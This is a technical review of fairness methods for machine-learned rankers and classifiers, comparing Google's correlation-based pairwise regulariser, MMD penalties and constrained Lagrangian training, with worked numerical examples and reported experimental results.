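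A later Google experiment on public data shows why the missing numbers matter. Prost and colleagues applied the correlation penalty to a model that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. As they raised the penalty weight, the gap in false positive rates between men and women fell from 0.14 to 0.02, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. In the version of the dataset that Han and colleagues describe, about 75% of people earn less than $50,000, so a model that predicted "less" for everyone would have been more accurate than the heavily penalised one and had no gap at all. Smaller penalty weights reduced accuracy much less, but a small gap is still not enough to judge a model by without knowing its accuracy.

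Another weakness of the recommender result is that it comes from one test model. Beutel and colleagues picked the model at random from a set, so they could not choose the best one, but a single model does not show how much the set varied. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews evidence that such differences can be large. In one study it describes, researchers trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Fairness varied so much between copies that the researchers questioned the value of common bias-reduction methods. Han and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary models trained on the census data. Over ten trials with different seeds and data splits, the gap in true positive rates between men and women averaged 7.9 percentage points, with a standard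 deviation of 2.9.

The fall from 35.6% to 2.6% is probably too large to be due to chance alone. The size of the remaining gap is much less certain, especially because the paper does not report how many pairs involved the tiny subgroup. It also gives no results from later months, although the ranker kept learning from new data.

### Later tests

The closest thing to a second test came from Google. In October 2019, Prost and colleagues, including several of the original researchers, applied the correlation penalty to another classifier setting and to a production recommender. In the recommender, it reduced the gap in pairwise accuracy, summed over levels of engagement, by 60%. This supports the earlier result, though they do not say whether they used the same recommender.

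The result for this classifier was much worse than the near-equality of the first. With the correlation penalty, the false positive rate for the protected group was still 5.22 times the rate for the majority, and with the MMD penalty it was 2.82 times. Prost and colleagues give no ratio for the model without a penalty, so the correlation penalty may have helped a great deal or hardly at all.

Prost and Beutel write that by November 2020, Google had launched improvements based on this line of work in several classifiers that moderate content quality. They give no before-and-after figures and mention no launch in a recommender. Google researchers used the MMD penalty again in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), which used the company's PaLM 2 language model to detect toxic comments. Classifiers built on the model's internal representations wrongly flagged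 comments that mentioned Muslims 2.24 times as often as comments that mentioned Christians. The penalty narrowed such gaps without a large loss of performance, and it worked better than asking the model in the prompt to be fair.

No outside group appears to have repeated either production experiment, and none could do so exactly without Google's data. *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, by a different team at Google, calls the recommender work an in-depth case study of one real-world problem. Outside researchers have tried related penalties on public data. *Addressing Marketing Bias in Product Recommendations* (2019) penalised the link between a recommender's errors and the market segment of the customer and product. On clothing and electronics reviews, this generally made the recommendations fairer with little loss of accuracy. But the model was trained on star ratings and used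 no randomised pairs.

A later test was closer to the pairwise method and had more mixed results. In *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained two small language models to rank passages for search queries. They compared passages containing more male words with passages containing more female words, and tried two penalties based on a smoothed form of pairwise accuracy. One penalty, which accounted for variation within each group, reduced the gap in pairwise accuracy from 0.043 to zero on the larger model, but the share of queries with the right passage in the top ten fell from 42.9% to 36.5%. The other, a simpler comparison of the two groups, widened the gap on the smaller model from 0.005 to 0.034. Both penalties aimed at the same kind of fairness, so a team cannot assume that a pairwise penalty will help without measuring the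 resulting model.

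## Why zero correlation does not mean equal accuracy

On inter-group pairs, the correlation penalised by the pairwise regulariser is zero when the average margin is the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to. Pairwise accuracy depends only on how many margins are positive, not on their size. A model can therefore have a penalty of zero and a large accuracy gap, or equal accuracy and a large penalty.

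### Equal averages, unequal accuracy

This example uses ten inter-group pairs with invented margins. The user clicked the group 1 item in five of them and the group 0 item in the other five.

| Clicked item | Margins | Average margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, −0.3 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Group 0 | 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.1 | 20% |

The averages match, so the correlation is zero, but accuracy differs by 60 percentage points. The penalty is already at its minimum, so it does not push the model to change during training.

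A single large margin offsets four small mistakes here. A flexible model can reach this state by changing one pair's margin. Suppose the margin of 0.9 started at 0.4, so that group 0's average was zero and the penalty was positive. Raising that margin to 0.9 removes the penalty without correcting a mistake, because the model already ranked the pair correctly.

The gap can be even larger. If scores run from 0 to 1, no margin exceeds 1, and an average margin of 0.1 is compatible with any accuracy from 10% to 100%. Accuracy is 10% if a tenth of the margins are 1 and the rest are ties, and 100% if every margin is 0.1.

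Equal averages would imply equal accuracy if the two groups' margins had distributions of the same shape and spread. Similar shapes may be why the penalty worked so well on inter-group pairs in Google's recommender, although Beutel and colleagues did not publish the margin distributions. If only the spread differs, accuracy can differ too. For example, if both groups' margins are normally distributed with an average of 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0.1 for one group and 0.4 for the other, their accuracies are 84% and 60%.

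### A large penalty on a fair model

Now suppose the margins are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1 when the user clicks a group 1 item, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 when the user clicks a group 0 item. Accuracy is 80% for both groups, so the model is fair on these pairs. But the average margins are 0.3 and 0.06, which gives a correlation of about 0.62. That is slightly more than the 0.6 in the earlier four-pair example, where one group's accuracy was 100% and the other's was 50%.

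The penalty therefore keeps pushing group 1's scores down and group 0's scores up. If training lowers every group 1 score by 0.12, the margins become 0.28 four times and −0.22 once for group 1, and 0.22 four times and 0.02 once for group 0. Both averages are now 0.18 and the penalty is zero. Group 1's accuracy is still 80%, but group 0's has risen to 100%, so the penalty has created a 20-point gap in a model that had none. As in the four-pair example, the ordinary loss would counteract part of this shift.

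### Evidence from classifiers

Penalties for classifiers can have the same weakness. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) examines linear surrogates, which use the model's score in place of its yes-or-no decision. One example is the covariance used by Zafar and colleagues. The paper shows that a classifier can satisfy such a surrogate perfectly and still be very unfair.

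One cause is that adding a constant to every score moves people across the decision threshold, and so changes each group's approval rate, without changing the covariance that a linear surrogate measures. The correlation penalty in the classifier paper has the same flaw, but the pairwise regulariser does not, because the constant cancels out of the margins and does not alter the ranking.

The other cause does carry over to ranking. Lohaus and colleagues trained a flexible classifier with various limits on the linear surrogate, using 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, the census records that Google's researchers had also used. Tightening the limit reduced the gap in approval rates only when they also forced the classifier to be simple. They explain that a complex model can satisfy the surrogate by changing its scores for a few selected people, which barely affects its decisions overall. Raising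 one margin from 0.4 to 0.9 works in the same way.

Lohaus and colleagues then compared methods on six datasets, requiring a surrogate value of zero. On Dutch census data, the linear surrogates produced fairly even approval rates with a simple linear model but not with a flexible one. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the surrogates made little or no improvement with either model. The experiments did not include rankers or neural networks of the size that production systems use, but those models are flexible too, so the results are a reason for caution.

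SearchFair, the method Lohaus and colleagues propose, trains with a surrogate but measures the actual gap after each training run. If one penalty weight leaves group A ahead and another leaves group B ahead, the method searches between them, halving the interval each time. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap changes continuously with the weight, so some weight in the interval must bring it to zero. One condition is that the training objective has a single lowest point, which is generally not true for neural networks. The guarantee also does not cover accuracy. On the Adult data, every method that achieved equal approval rates came close to giving everyone the same prediction.

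A later paper, *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), defines the "surrogate-fairness gap" as the true gap between groups minus the gap in the surrogate. In the first example above, the gap in the surrogate is zero, so the surrogate-fairness gap is the full 60 points. The paper attributes much of the problem to examples very far from the decision boundary, because a linear surrogate weights each example in proportion to its distance. Such examples made up 7.6% of the Adult data and 5.1% of COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and the classifiers gave almost all of them a positive prediction.

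### Closer approximations

A surrogate can come closer to accuracy by following the shape of a step, which is 0 for a negative margin and 1 for a positive one. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, proposed the curve

tanh(c × max(0, score)).

The curve is zero for negative scores and levels off at 1 for large positive ones. They prove that it approaches the step as c grows, and used c = 3 in their experiments. Applied to the margins in the first example, the curve averages 0.43 for group 1 and 0.20 for group 0. The surrogate gap is now 0.23, which is in the right direction but smaller than the true gap of 0.60. With c = 10, it would be 0.57.

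A larger c makes the curve flatter almost everywhere, and a flat curve provides no gradient for training. Padh and colleagues chose c = 3 as a compromise. On four public datasets, their method lost less accuracy than the other fairness methods they compared it with. Methods that achieved smaller gaps often lost much more accuracy and made nearly constant predictions.

They did not try their curve on ranking, where it would have a drawback. The curve is flat for negative margins, so the penalty would have no direct effect on the four wrongly ranked group 0 pairs in the example. It could act directly only on pairs the model already ranks correctly, and it would close the gap mainly by shrinking group 1's margins of 0.2.

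Yao and colleagues instead use a steep sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and slopes on both sides of zero, so narrow mistakes still produce a gradient. Because the curve is bounded, it also allows a simple guarantee about the true gap, and no such guarantee exists for the correlation. If the curve is within γ of the step for every example, each group's average is off by at most γ, so the true gap is at most the surrogate gap plus 2γ.

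Yao and colleagues give a tighter bound, half the surrogate gap plus γ, but it cannot be right for a curve that runs from 0 to 1. As the curve approaches the step, the surrogate gap becomes the true gap, which cannot be at most half of itself. Even the looser bound is useful only if few examples lie near zero, where a sigmoid is about one half but the step is 0 or 1.

Steep curves also produce only small gradients for badly misranked pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in ordinary ranking losses, without a fairness term, in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*. They found that training can stall while severe mistakes are still common, and they favour a loss whose gradient grows with the size of the mistake. If a surrogate closely follows the step function, its gradient shrinks as the mistake gets larger. A penalty based on smoothed pairwise accuracy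 can also backfire, as it did in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

Researchers have continued to improve surrogates for classifiers. *SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) introduced one that makes the trained model meet its fairness limit as the amount of data grows. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) reports that rescaling surrogate curves brought a model's disparity much closer to the limit set in training, while accuracy stayed high. Both papers use surrogates that approximate the classifier's decision, which a correlation does not do.

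### The MMD penalty

Prost and colleagues at Google replaced the correlation with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the full distributions of scores in the two groups. They called the general method MinDiff because each version minimises a difference between two groups.

For ranking, let a₁, …, aₘ be the margins of inter-group pairs whose clicked item is from group 0, and b₁, …, bₙ the margins of those whose clicked item is from group 1. The penalty is

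MMD = (1/m²) Σ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + (1/n²) Σ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − (2/mn) Σ k(aᵢ, bⱼ),

where each sum runs over all combinations of i and j. (Strictly speaking, this is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy.) The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two numbers are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / l²),

which equals 1 when x and y are the same and falls towards 0 when they are much further apart than the length l. The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity across groups. If the groups have the same distribution, margins are as similar across groups as within them, and the terms cancel.

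In the first example, with l = 0.1, the average similarity is 0.68 within each group and 0.003 between the groups. The MMD is therefore about 1.35, close to its maximum of 2, even though the correlation is zero.

With a Gaussian kernel, the population MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Identical distributions have the same share of positive margins, so a population MMD of zero implies equal inter-group accuracy. It does not rule out gaps in intra-group accuracy, because the penalty uses the same margins and group differences as the correlation.

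*A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2020) uses another measure that is zero only when two quantities are independent. This measure, maximal correlation, is the highest correlation obtainable by transforming the two quantities in any way. One such transformation replaces each margin with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The resulting correlation with group membership is zero exactly when the accuracies are equal, so a maximal correlation of zero also guarantees equal accuracy.

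But training does not reach a population value of zero, and a small MMD guarantees very little. Suppose all of group 1's margins are 0.001 and all of group 0's are −0.001. Accuracy is 100% for group 1 and 0% for group 0, the largest gap possible. With l = 0.1, the kernel has almost the same value for every pair of margins, so the MMD is only 0.0008. The correlation penalty would detect the gap, because it divides by the spread of the margins and would equal 1.

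Like the correlation, the MMD can also penalise a model that is equally accurate for both groups. In the example where both groups have an accuracy of 80% but different average margins, the MMD is about 1.28, nearly as high as in the example with a gap of 60 points. This is because the MMD penalises any difference between the distributions, even one that doesn't affect the order of any pair.

### What MMD changed in Google's tests

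Prost and colleagues compared the correlation and MMD penalties on the Adult data, using a small neural network and averaging each result over twenty training runs. The penalties performed similarly at small weights. At large weights, the correlation penalty reduced the gap in false positive rates only to 0.02, with 65% accuracy, while MMD reduced it to below 0.01 and kept accuracy above 83%.

The correlation matches only the means of the two groups' scores. Prost and colleagues say that it also matches the variances, and suggest that it stalled because it matches nothing else. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate this cause, since the heavy penalty weight that reduced accuracy so much may have disrupted training in other ways.

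The length l also needs tuning. It worked best between about 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the model's predictions. With much shorter lengths, accuracy fell sharply, probably because the kernel then treats even tiny differences between scores as important.

The production classifier used a decision threshold that gave a fixed recall, so it caught a fixed share of the true positives. The ratio of false positive rates was 2.82 with MMD and 5.22 with the correlation. The lower ratio with MMD therefore did not come simply from flagging fewer items.

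In the production recommender, the correlation penalty had left 40% of the original gap in pairwise accuracy. MMD cut that remainder by 65%, to about 14% of the original, with a neutral effect on the system's overall performance in online tests. This further reduction is the most direct evidence that matching average margins leaves part of the accuracy gap open in a real ranker. It is not conclusive, because Prost and colleagues do not report the penalty weights, and a stronger setting could explain some of the difference. Very large models may also satisfy either penalty on the training data while the gap remains on new data.

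### When a surrogate leads to the right decisions

Training with a surrogate that fails for some models may still produce a good model. In a November 2026 paper, Song and colleagues ask whether the model that minimises the surrogate objective makes the same decisions as the model that minimises the true objective, which combines the error rate with the gap between groups. Statisticians call this agreement Fisher consistency.

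To state the result, they first work out the best decisions under the true objective. Consider a lender who wants more equal approval rates, treats both kinds of error as equally costly and cannot use group membership in the decision. For a person with features x, let η(x) be the probability that they would repay and q(x) the probability that they belong to group 1, and let p be group 1's share of the population. The best rule is to approve the loan when

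η(x) − ½ − λ(q(x) − p) > 0.

Without the last term, the lender approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay. The last term makes the lender require a higher probability of repayment from people whose features are typical of group 1 and a lower one from others.

Song and colleagues then prove which pairs of smooth losses lead to this rule. Their conditions concern the slopes of the losses at a score of zero, where the decision changes. The condition specific to fairness is that the slope of the accuracy loss for people who repay, minus its slope for people who do not, must equal the slope of the fairness loss for group 1 minus its slope for group 0. The logistic loss, a standard choice for classifiers, and the covariance of Zafar and colleagues meet this condition, since both differences are −1. If an engineer doubled the fairness loss, the condition would fail, and training would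 aim for the best decisions under twice the intended penalty weight.

For the logistic pair, there is also a limit on how much imperfect training can worsen the true objective. The true objective's excess over its best possible value is at most the square root of half the surrogate objective's excess over its own. For example, if training comes within 0.02 of the lowest possible surrogate value, the decisions are within 0.1 of the best possible true value.

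This result is compatible with Lohaus and colleagues' finding that the same covariance is unreliable, because Song and colleagues consider the best of all possible functions with unlimited data, while Lohaus and colleagues trained particular kinds of model on finite samples. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) stresses that standard consistency results require the available models to include one that performs as well as the best possible classifier. This assumption is hard to defend when outside requirements such as interpretability or fairness restrict the choice of model. Fisher consistency also guarantees only the right compromise for a given λ, and the gap may still be large there.

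A credit experiment by Song and colleagues shows how much λ matters. They trained a classifier on 150,000 borrowers to predict serious late payment and compared people under 25 with everyone else. Without a fairness term, the gap in true positive rates was 12.7 percentage points. At λ = 0.9, it was 0.15 points, with almost no change in the cost of errors. At λ = 2, it was 48.9 points. Their fairness term keeps its sign, so it keeps pushing in the same direction after the gap has closed, and above a certain λ the accuracy loss is too weak to counteract it.

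The correlation penalty avoids this runaway effect. Its absolute value reverses the push when the other group gains the advantage, and dividing by the standard deviations keeps the penalty between 0 and 1. But these two features also prevent the penalty from being a sum over individual examples, which the theorem requires it to be.

The proof also does not cover pairs, because it finds the best score for each person separately, and the margins between items cannot vary independently. If item X scores 0.2 above item Y and Y scores 0.3 above item Z, then X must score 0.5 above Z. A consistency proof for the pairwise regulariser would have to handle these dependencies between pairs, as well as the mismatch between the regulariser and the ranker's main loss, which is computed on one item at a time and on different data. Even then, the proof would describe only the best possible model, and a ranker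 with a penalty of zero could still have the 80% and 20% accuracies of the first example.

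## Fixed penalties and stated constraints

Even if a penalty measured the accuracy gap perfectly, training would still have to reduce the gap to an agreed level. The penalty weight sets how much extra training loss is acceptable for each unit of reduction in the penalty, but it doesn't specify the level the gap must reach.

### What a penalty weight controls

If the penalty weight λ is 0.5, a change to the model that lowers the correlation by 0.1 lowers the penalty term by 0.05. The change therefore reduces the total loss if it adds less than 0.05 to the rest of the training loss. The correlation could end up at 0.3 or at 0.01, depending on how many such changes the data allow, which nobody knows beforehand.

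The objective limits how much the penalty can raise the training loss, but it sets no similar limit on the gap. At the minimum of the whole objective, the training loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at most λ times the reduction in the absolute correlation, because otherwise the model trained without the penalty would have a lower total. Since an absolute correlation never exceeds 1, the extra loss never exceeds λ.

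The recommender paper's objective is printed without a penalty weight, which amounts to fixing λ = 1, so the trade-off between accuracy and fairness cannot be adjusted. The effect of this fixed weight depends on the scale of the loss. If engineers sum the loss over 1,000 examples instead of averaging it, the loss counts a thousand times as much, and the same regulariser has almost no influence. In *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues at Google grant that the method has no parameter to tune, but point out that a team therefore cannot choose how much accuracy to trade for fairness.

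Adding a weight restores the control but requires a search. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue for constraints over fixed penalties. They illustrate the search with a neural network that recognises handwritten digits and may keep at most half of its connections. They penalised the share of connections in use. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly halved the interval between those weights on a logarithmic scale and reached 50.5% on the fifth attempt, with a weight of 0.221. The search took seven complete training runs.

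A fairness experiment by Troxell and colleagues shows how abruptly the result can change with the penalty's weight. They trained a model to predict employees' wages under ten constraints, each requiring the average error to be almost zero for one of ten overlapping groups, such as managers or people over 50. With a weight of 0.01 or 1, the model met one constraint. With a weight of 10 it met nine, and with a weight of 100 it met all ten, but its squared error was then 0.0933. Another method met all ten with a squared error of 0.0834, so the penalty had increased the error more than necessary.

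A penalty weight found for one system is also little help with the next. Ramirez and colleagues point out that its effect depends on the units of the loss and the penalty, and on the model's architecture, but a maximum gap of two percentage points means the same thing for every model. They also argue that a stated gap makes teams more accountable, because anyone who reads the specification can see when the limit is raised from two points to five, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes the fairness requirement but looks like routine tuning.

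### Minimising a cosine under a limit

A search over weights assumes that a suitable weight exists. In a problem that Ramirez and colleagues adapt from an earlier blog post, none does. The task is to

minimise cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2.

One can think of x as a setting of the model, with error cos(x) and fairness gap sin(x). As x increases, the error falls from 1 to 0 and the gap rises from 0 to 1. The best permitted choice is therefore the largest x that keeps the gap within the limit ε, which is where sin(x) = ε. For ε = 0.5, x is π/6 and the error is about 0.87.

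The penalised version drops the limit and minimises cos(x) + c sin(x) for some fixed weight c. At x = 0, this sum is 1. At x = π/2, it is c. Everywhere in between, it is higher than at the lower of the two ends:

| Weight c | Sum at x = 0 | Sum at x = π/6 | Sum at x = π/2 | Minimum at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.58 | π/2 (gap 1) |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.9 | π/2 (gap 1) |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.42 | 1.1 | 0 (gap 0) |

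Below c = 1, the minimum is where it would be with no limit. Above c = 1, it has no gap and the largest possible error. At c = 1, the two ends tie. No weight puts the minimum at x = π/6. The textbook method for constrained problems chooses the weight that balances the slopes of the two functions at π/6. This is the 0.58 in the first row, but it makes π/6 the highest point of the sum instead of the lowest.

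The cause is non-convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Here both functions curve the other way, so their weighted sum does too, and its lowest points are at the edges of its domain. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the right weight does recover the constrained answer for a convex problem, but neural networks rarely give convex problems.

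Three hypothetical rankers show the same effect without calculus. Ranker A makes errors on 10% of pairs and has a gap of 20 percentage points. Ranker B makes errors on 16% and has a gap of 10 points, and ranker C makes errors on 20% and has no gap. If the company allows a gap of up to 10 points, B is the best choice. But B has a lower sum of error and λ × gap than A only if λ is above 0.6, and a lower sum than C only if λ is below 0.4, so minimising the sum always selects A or C.

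The trouble comes from penalising the whole gap when only the part above the limit matters. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, one can instead minimise

cos(x) + 2 × max(0, sin(x) − 0.5).

This equals 1 at both ends and 0.87 at π/6, so the minimum is now the right answer, even though the weight is still fixed. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt such penalties from their criticism.

The correlation penalty is of the exempt kind for one limit, a correlation of zero. An absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so its slope does not shrink as the correlation does, and a large enough fixed weight can hold the correlation at exactly zero. In the example with three rankers, any λ above 0.5 selects C. If a team instead wants a correlation of at most 0.1, there may be no weight that selects the lowest-loss model within that limit. The team also cannot tell beforehand whether the recommender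 paper's weight of 1 is large enough to reach zero.

### Adjusting the weight during training

Constrained training starts from the limit and finds the weight along the way. The usual method uses the Lagrangian, which for a single fairness gap is

training loss + λ × (gap − ε).

Here λ is a multiplier that changes during training. It usually starts at zero, and each round has three steps:

1. Measure the current gap.
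2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η × (gap − ε)), where η is a step size.
3. Adjust the model to lower the Lagrangian, using the new λ.

Suppose the limit ε is 0.02 and η is 5. If the first gap is 0.10, λ rises from 0 to 0.4. If the next gap is 0.08, λ rises to 0.7. It keeps rising for as long as the gap exceeds the limit. Once the gap drops to 0.01, which is below the limit, λ falls by 0.05 and accuracy gets more weight in training. Setting η to zero keeps λ constant, which makes the method a fixed penalty again.

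The engineers still have to choose η, but it matters less than λ did, because it affects how training approaches the limit, not where the limit is. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on 400 points in two classes, requiring the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and then as step sizes. None of the penalty weights came within a percentage point of the target. The average probability was 54% at a weight of 1 and 75% at the next value, 2.15. When used as step sizes, 15 of the 20 values met the target, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to grow in time. The constrained models were also more accurate, at 84% against 74% for the nearest penalised model.

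The multiplier settled at 1.83 in nearly all the successful runs. This value is between two of the penalty weights tested, and the researchers accept that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. The experiment is therefore evidence that constrained training saves effort, but it does not show that penalties cannot reach the target. A constrained run took about 5% longer than a penalised one in this experiment and under 2% longer in the digit experiment.

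Adjusting the multiplier does not by itself overcome non-convexity. In the cosine problem, the Lagrangian is hill-shaped for every λ, so training keeps moving towards one end. The multiplier then pushes it back, and the process either oscillates around the answer or stops at an end. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the updates by making the multiplier depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated past ones. With strong damping, the method found the right x at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. The damping would have to be tuned separately for a real network, and they concede that this discourages people from using such methods.

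### From classifiers to pairs

These examples use smooth functions, but pairwise accuracy jumps whenever two items swap places, so step 3 has no useful gradient. Two 2018 papers addressed this problem for classifiers.

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the fairness constraints into penalties that change during training. If a classifier approves too few people from group 1, the method raises the penalty for rejecting a member of that group. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains a new classifier to minimise error plus penalties, and the method measures the gaps between groups and adjusts the penalties again. It stops when changing the classifier or the penalties alone would not improve the result by more than a chosen amount. The output is a random mixture of all the trained classifiers, and its error on the training data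 is nearly the lowest of any mixture that meets the constraints.

This avoids differentiating the gap, but the proof assumes that the learning algorithm finds the classifier that minimises its objective in each round. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation, the version in the open-source package Fairlearn works with any standard model that can be fitted and make predictions, and the model needs no information about the groups or the constraint. Agarwal and colleagues contrast the method with others that enforce weaker conditions, "such as lack of correlation", and typically have guarantees only under strong assumptions about the data.

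Their framework covers rates that are conditional on something outside the model's control, such as whether a person really repaid. It excludes rates that are conditional on the model's decision, such as the share of approved applicants who default. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) provides an algorithm with guarantees for those too. Pairwise accuracy is the first, easier kind of rate, because it is conditional on which item the user clicked.

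Training needs the slope of the gap to adjust the model, but only the gap's value to adjust the multipliers. The proxy-Lagrangian method of Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, 2018) therefore adjusts the model with a smooth surrogate and the multipliers with the real gap. A related paper, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), applies the method to rate constraints, which limit how often a classifier makes positive or negative decisions on chosen sets of data. A 2016 algorithm for such constraints worked only for linear classifiers.

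Narasimhan and colleagues carried the method over to ranking by treating each pair as an example and "the clicked item scores higher" as a positive decision. Let A₀₁ be the accuracy on pairs with a clicked item from group 0 and an unclicked item from group 1, and let A₁₀ be the accuracy on pairs the other way round. The aim is to keep both Δ₀₁ = A₀₁ − A₁₀ and Δ₁₀ = A₁₀ − A₀₁ at or below ε. Training adjusts the model to minimise

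w₀ × ranking loss + w₁ × (Δ̃₀₁ − ε) + w₂ × (Δ̃₁₀ − ε),

where the tilde marks a surrogate, and it adjusts the weights to maximise

w₁ × (Δ₀₁ − ε) + w₂ × (Δ₁₀ − ε).

The three weights are never negative and always add up to 1. If group 0 is ahead by more than ε, the first term in the second line is positive, and weight moves to w₁. If both differences are within the limit, both terms are negative, and weight moves back to w₀, which means to accuracy. (The version printed in the ranking paper maximises accuracy but keeps the plus signs before the constraint terms, which would reward a gap. The original by Cotter and colleagues has the signs right.)

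If the surrogate is misleading, as when average margins match but accuracies do not, the real gap still exceeds ε and the weight on the constraint keeps rising. The pairwise regulariser, by contrast, exerts no pressure on the model once the correlation is zero. The constrained method also handles several groups without manual tuning, since each constraint has its own weight.

### What the theorem promises and requires

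The ranking paper restates a theorem by Cotter and colleagues. After T steps, take the T models that training passed through and serve each with equal probability. For suitable step sizes, the following hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where the randomness comes from the minibatches:

- The expected surrogate accuracy falls short of the best surrogate accuracy among models with Δ̃₀₁ ≤ ε and Δ̃₁₀ ≤ ε by at most an amount of order 1/√T.
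- The expected values of Δ₀₁ and Δ₁₀ exceed ε by at most an amount of order 1/(w̄₀√T), where w̄₀ is the average weight on the ranking loss.

Both amounts leave out logarithmic factors. Taking four times as many steps roughly halves the possible excess. The second statement is about the real gap, and no comparable statement exists for the correlation penalty. But the second statement depends on several conditions.

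The model's parameters must come from a compact convex set. "Compact" here means that the set is bounded and includes its edges, and "convex" means that any weighted average of two allowed settings is also allowed. A deep network can meet this condition if, for example, every weight is limited to between −10 and 10.

The surrogate for accuracy must never exceed the true accuracy and must be concave in the model's parameters. The surrogates for the differences must never fall below the true differences and must be convex in the parameters. A linear ranker can meet these requirements with hinge functions because its margins are linear in its weights. In a network with several layers, the margins depend on products of weights from different layers, and convexity is lost. Cotter and colleagues also have a result for non-convex models, but it assumes a routine that approximately minimises any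 objective it is given. They call this assumption unrealistic and use ordinary gradient training in practice.

The guarantee also applies to a random mixture of models, not to a single model. In the three-ranker example, serving A and C half the time each gives an average error of 15% and an average gap of 10 points, which is better than B. Mixing rankers restores the trade-offs that non-convexity removes. But if one ranker favours group 0 by 20 points and another favours group 1 by 20 points, an equal mixture has an expected gap of zero even though every request goes to a ranker with a 20-point gap.

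Mixtures are also awkward to run. The same model must score all the candidates for a request, and a user who reloads the page may see a different order. Cotter and colleagues prove that a mixture never needs more than one model beyond the number of constraints, so two groups with two constraints need at most three models. Three groups have six inter-group accuracies. The ranking paper's general formula limits every difference between them separately, which takes 30 constraints and allows up to 31 models.

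Finally, some model must satisfy the surrogate constraints with a margin, because training adjusts the model using only the surrogates. Without this margin, w̄₀ could be close to zero, and the permitted excess 1/(w̄₀√T) could be very large.

With standard hinges, no model can meet a surrogate limit of 0.01. For a pair with margin m, the usual upper bound on a correct ranking is max(0, 1 + m) and the usual lower bound is min(1, m), so the upper bound exceeds the lower one by at least 1 at every margin. Δ̃₀₁ takes the upper bound for the first kind of pair and subtracts the lower bound for the second, and Δ̃₁₀ does the reverse. The two surrogates therefore sum to at least 2, and at least one of them is 1 or more, even for a perfectly fair ranker. Since no model meets the limit, the first statement of the theorem compares the result with the best member of an empty set.

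The ranking paper describes its surrogates only as "hinge-based", and a less strict pair of bounds might avoid this problem. The method can also work without its theorem, because the weights still respond to the real gap. But measurement is then the only evidence of what it achieves on a deep network, as with the penalty.

### Seven comparisons with the penalty

Narasimhan and colleagues compared the two approaches on five ranking tasks and two regression tasks, in which a model predicts a number. For regression, they paired the examples and measured how often the model gave the higher prediction to the example with the higher true value. They set a maximum gap of 0.01, or one percentage point, in every task.

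The tasks vary widely. The simulated task has 5,000 queries with 11 candidates each and a minority group of about 10%. The business matching task uses a company's own data on chain and non-chain businesses. The comment task ranks 127,820 Wikipedia discussion comments by toxicity and compares those that contain the word "gay" with the others. The expert search task ranks people by expertise on a topic and compares women with men. The crime tasks treat the percentage of Black residents in a community as a continuous attribute. The law school task predicts students' grades.

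Each cell in the table gives the model's test performance followed by its fairness gap. Performance is overall pairwise accuracy for ranking (higher is better) and mean squared error for regression (lower is better).

| Task | No fairness term | Pairwise regulariser | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ranking | 0.92, gap 0.28 | 0.84, gap 0.04 | 0.86, gap 0.01 |
| Business matching | 0.70, gap 0.06 | 0.69, gap 0.05 | 0.68, gap 0.00 |
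| Toxic comments | 0.97, gap 0.10 | 0.95, gap 0.01 | 0.96, gap 0.01 |
| W3C expert search | 0.53, gap 0.96 | 0.55, gap 0.09 | 0.54, gap 0.10 |
| Crime, ranking | 0.93, gap 0.18 | 0.91, gap 0.10 | 0.81, gap 0.04 |
| Law school, regression | 0.142, gap 0.30 | 0.167, gap 0.06 | 0.143, gap 0.02 |
| Crime, regression | 0.021, gap 0.33 | 0.033, gap 0.02 | 0.028, gap 0.03 |

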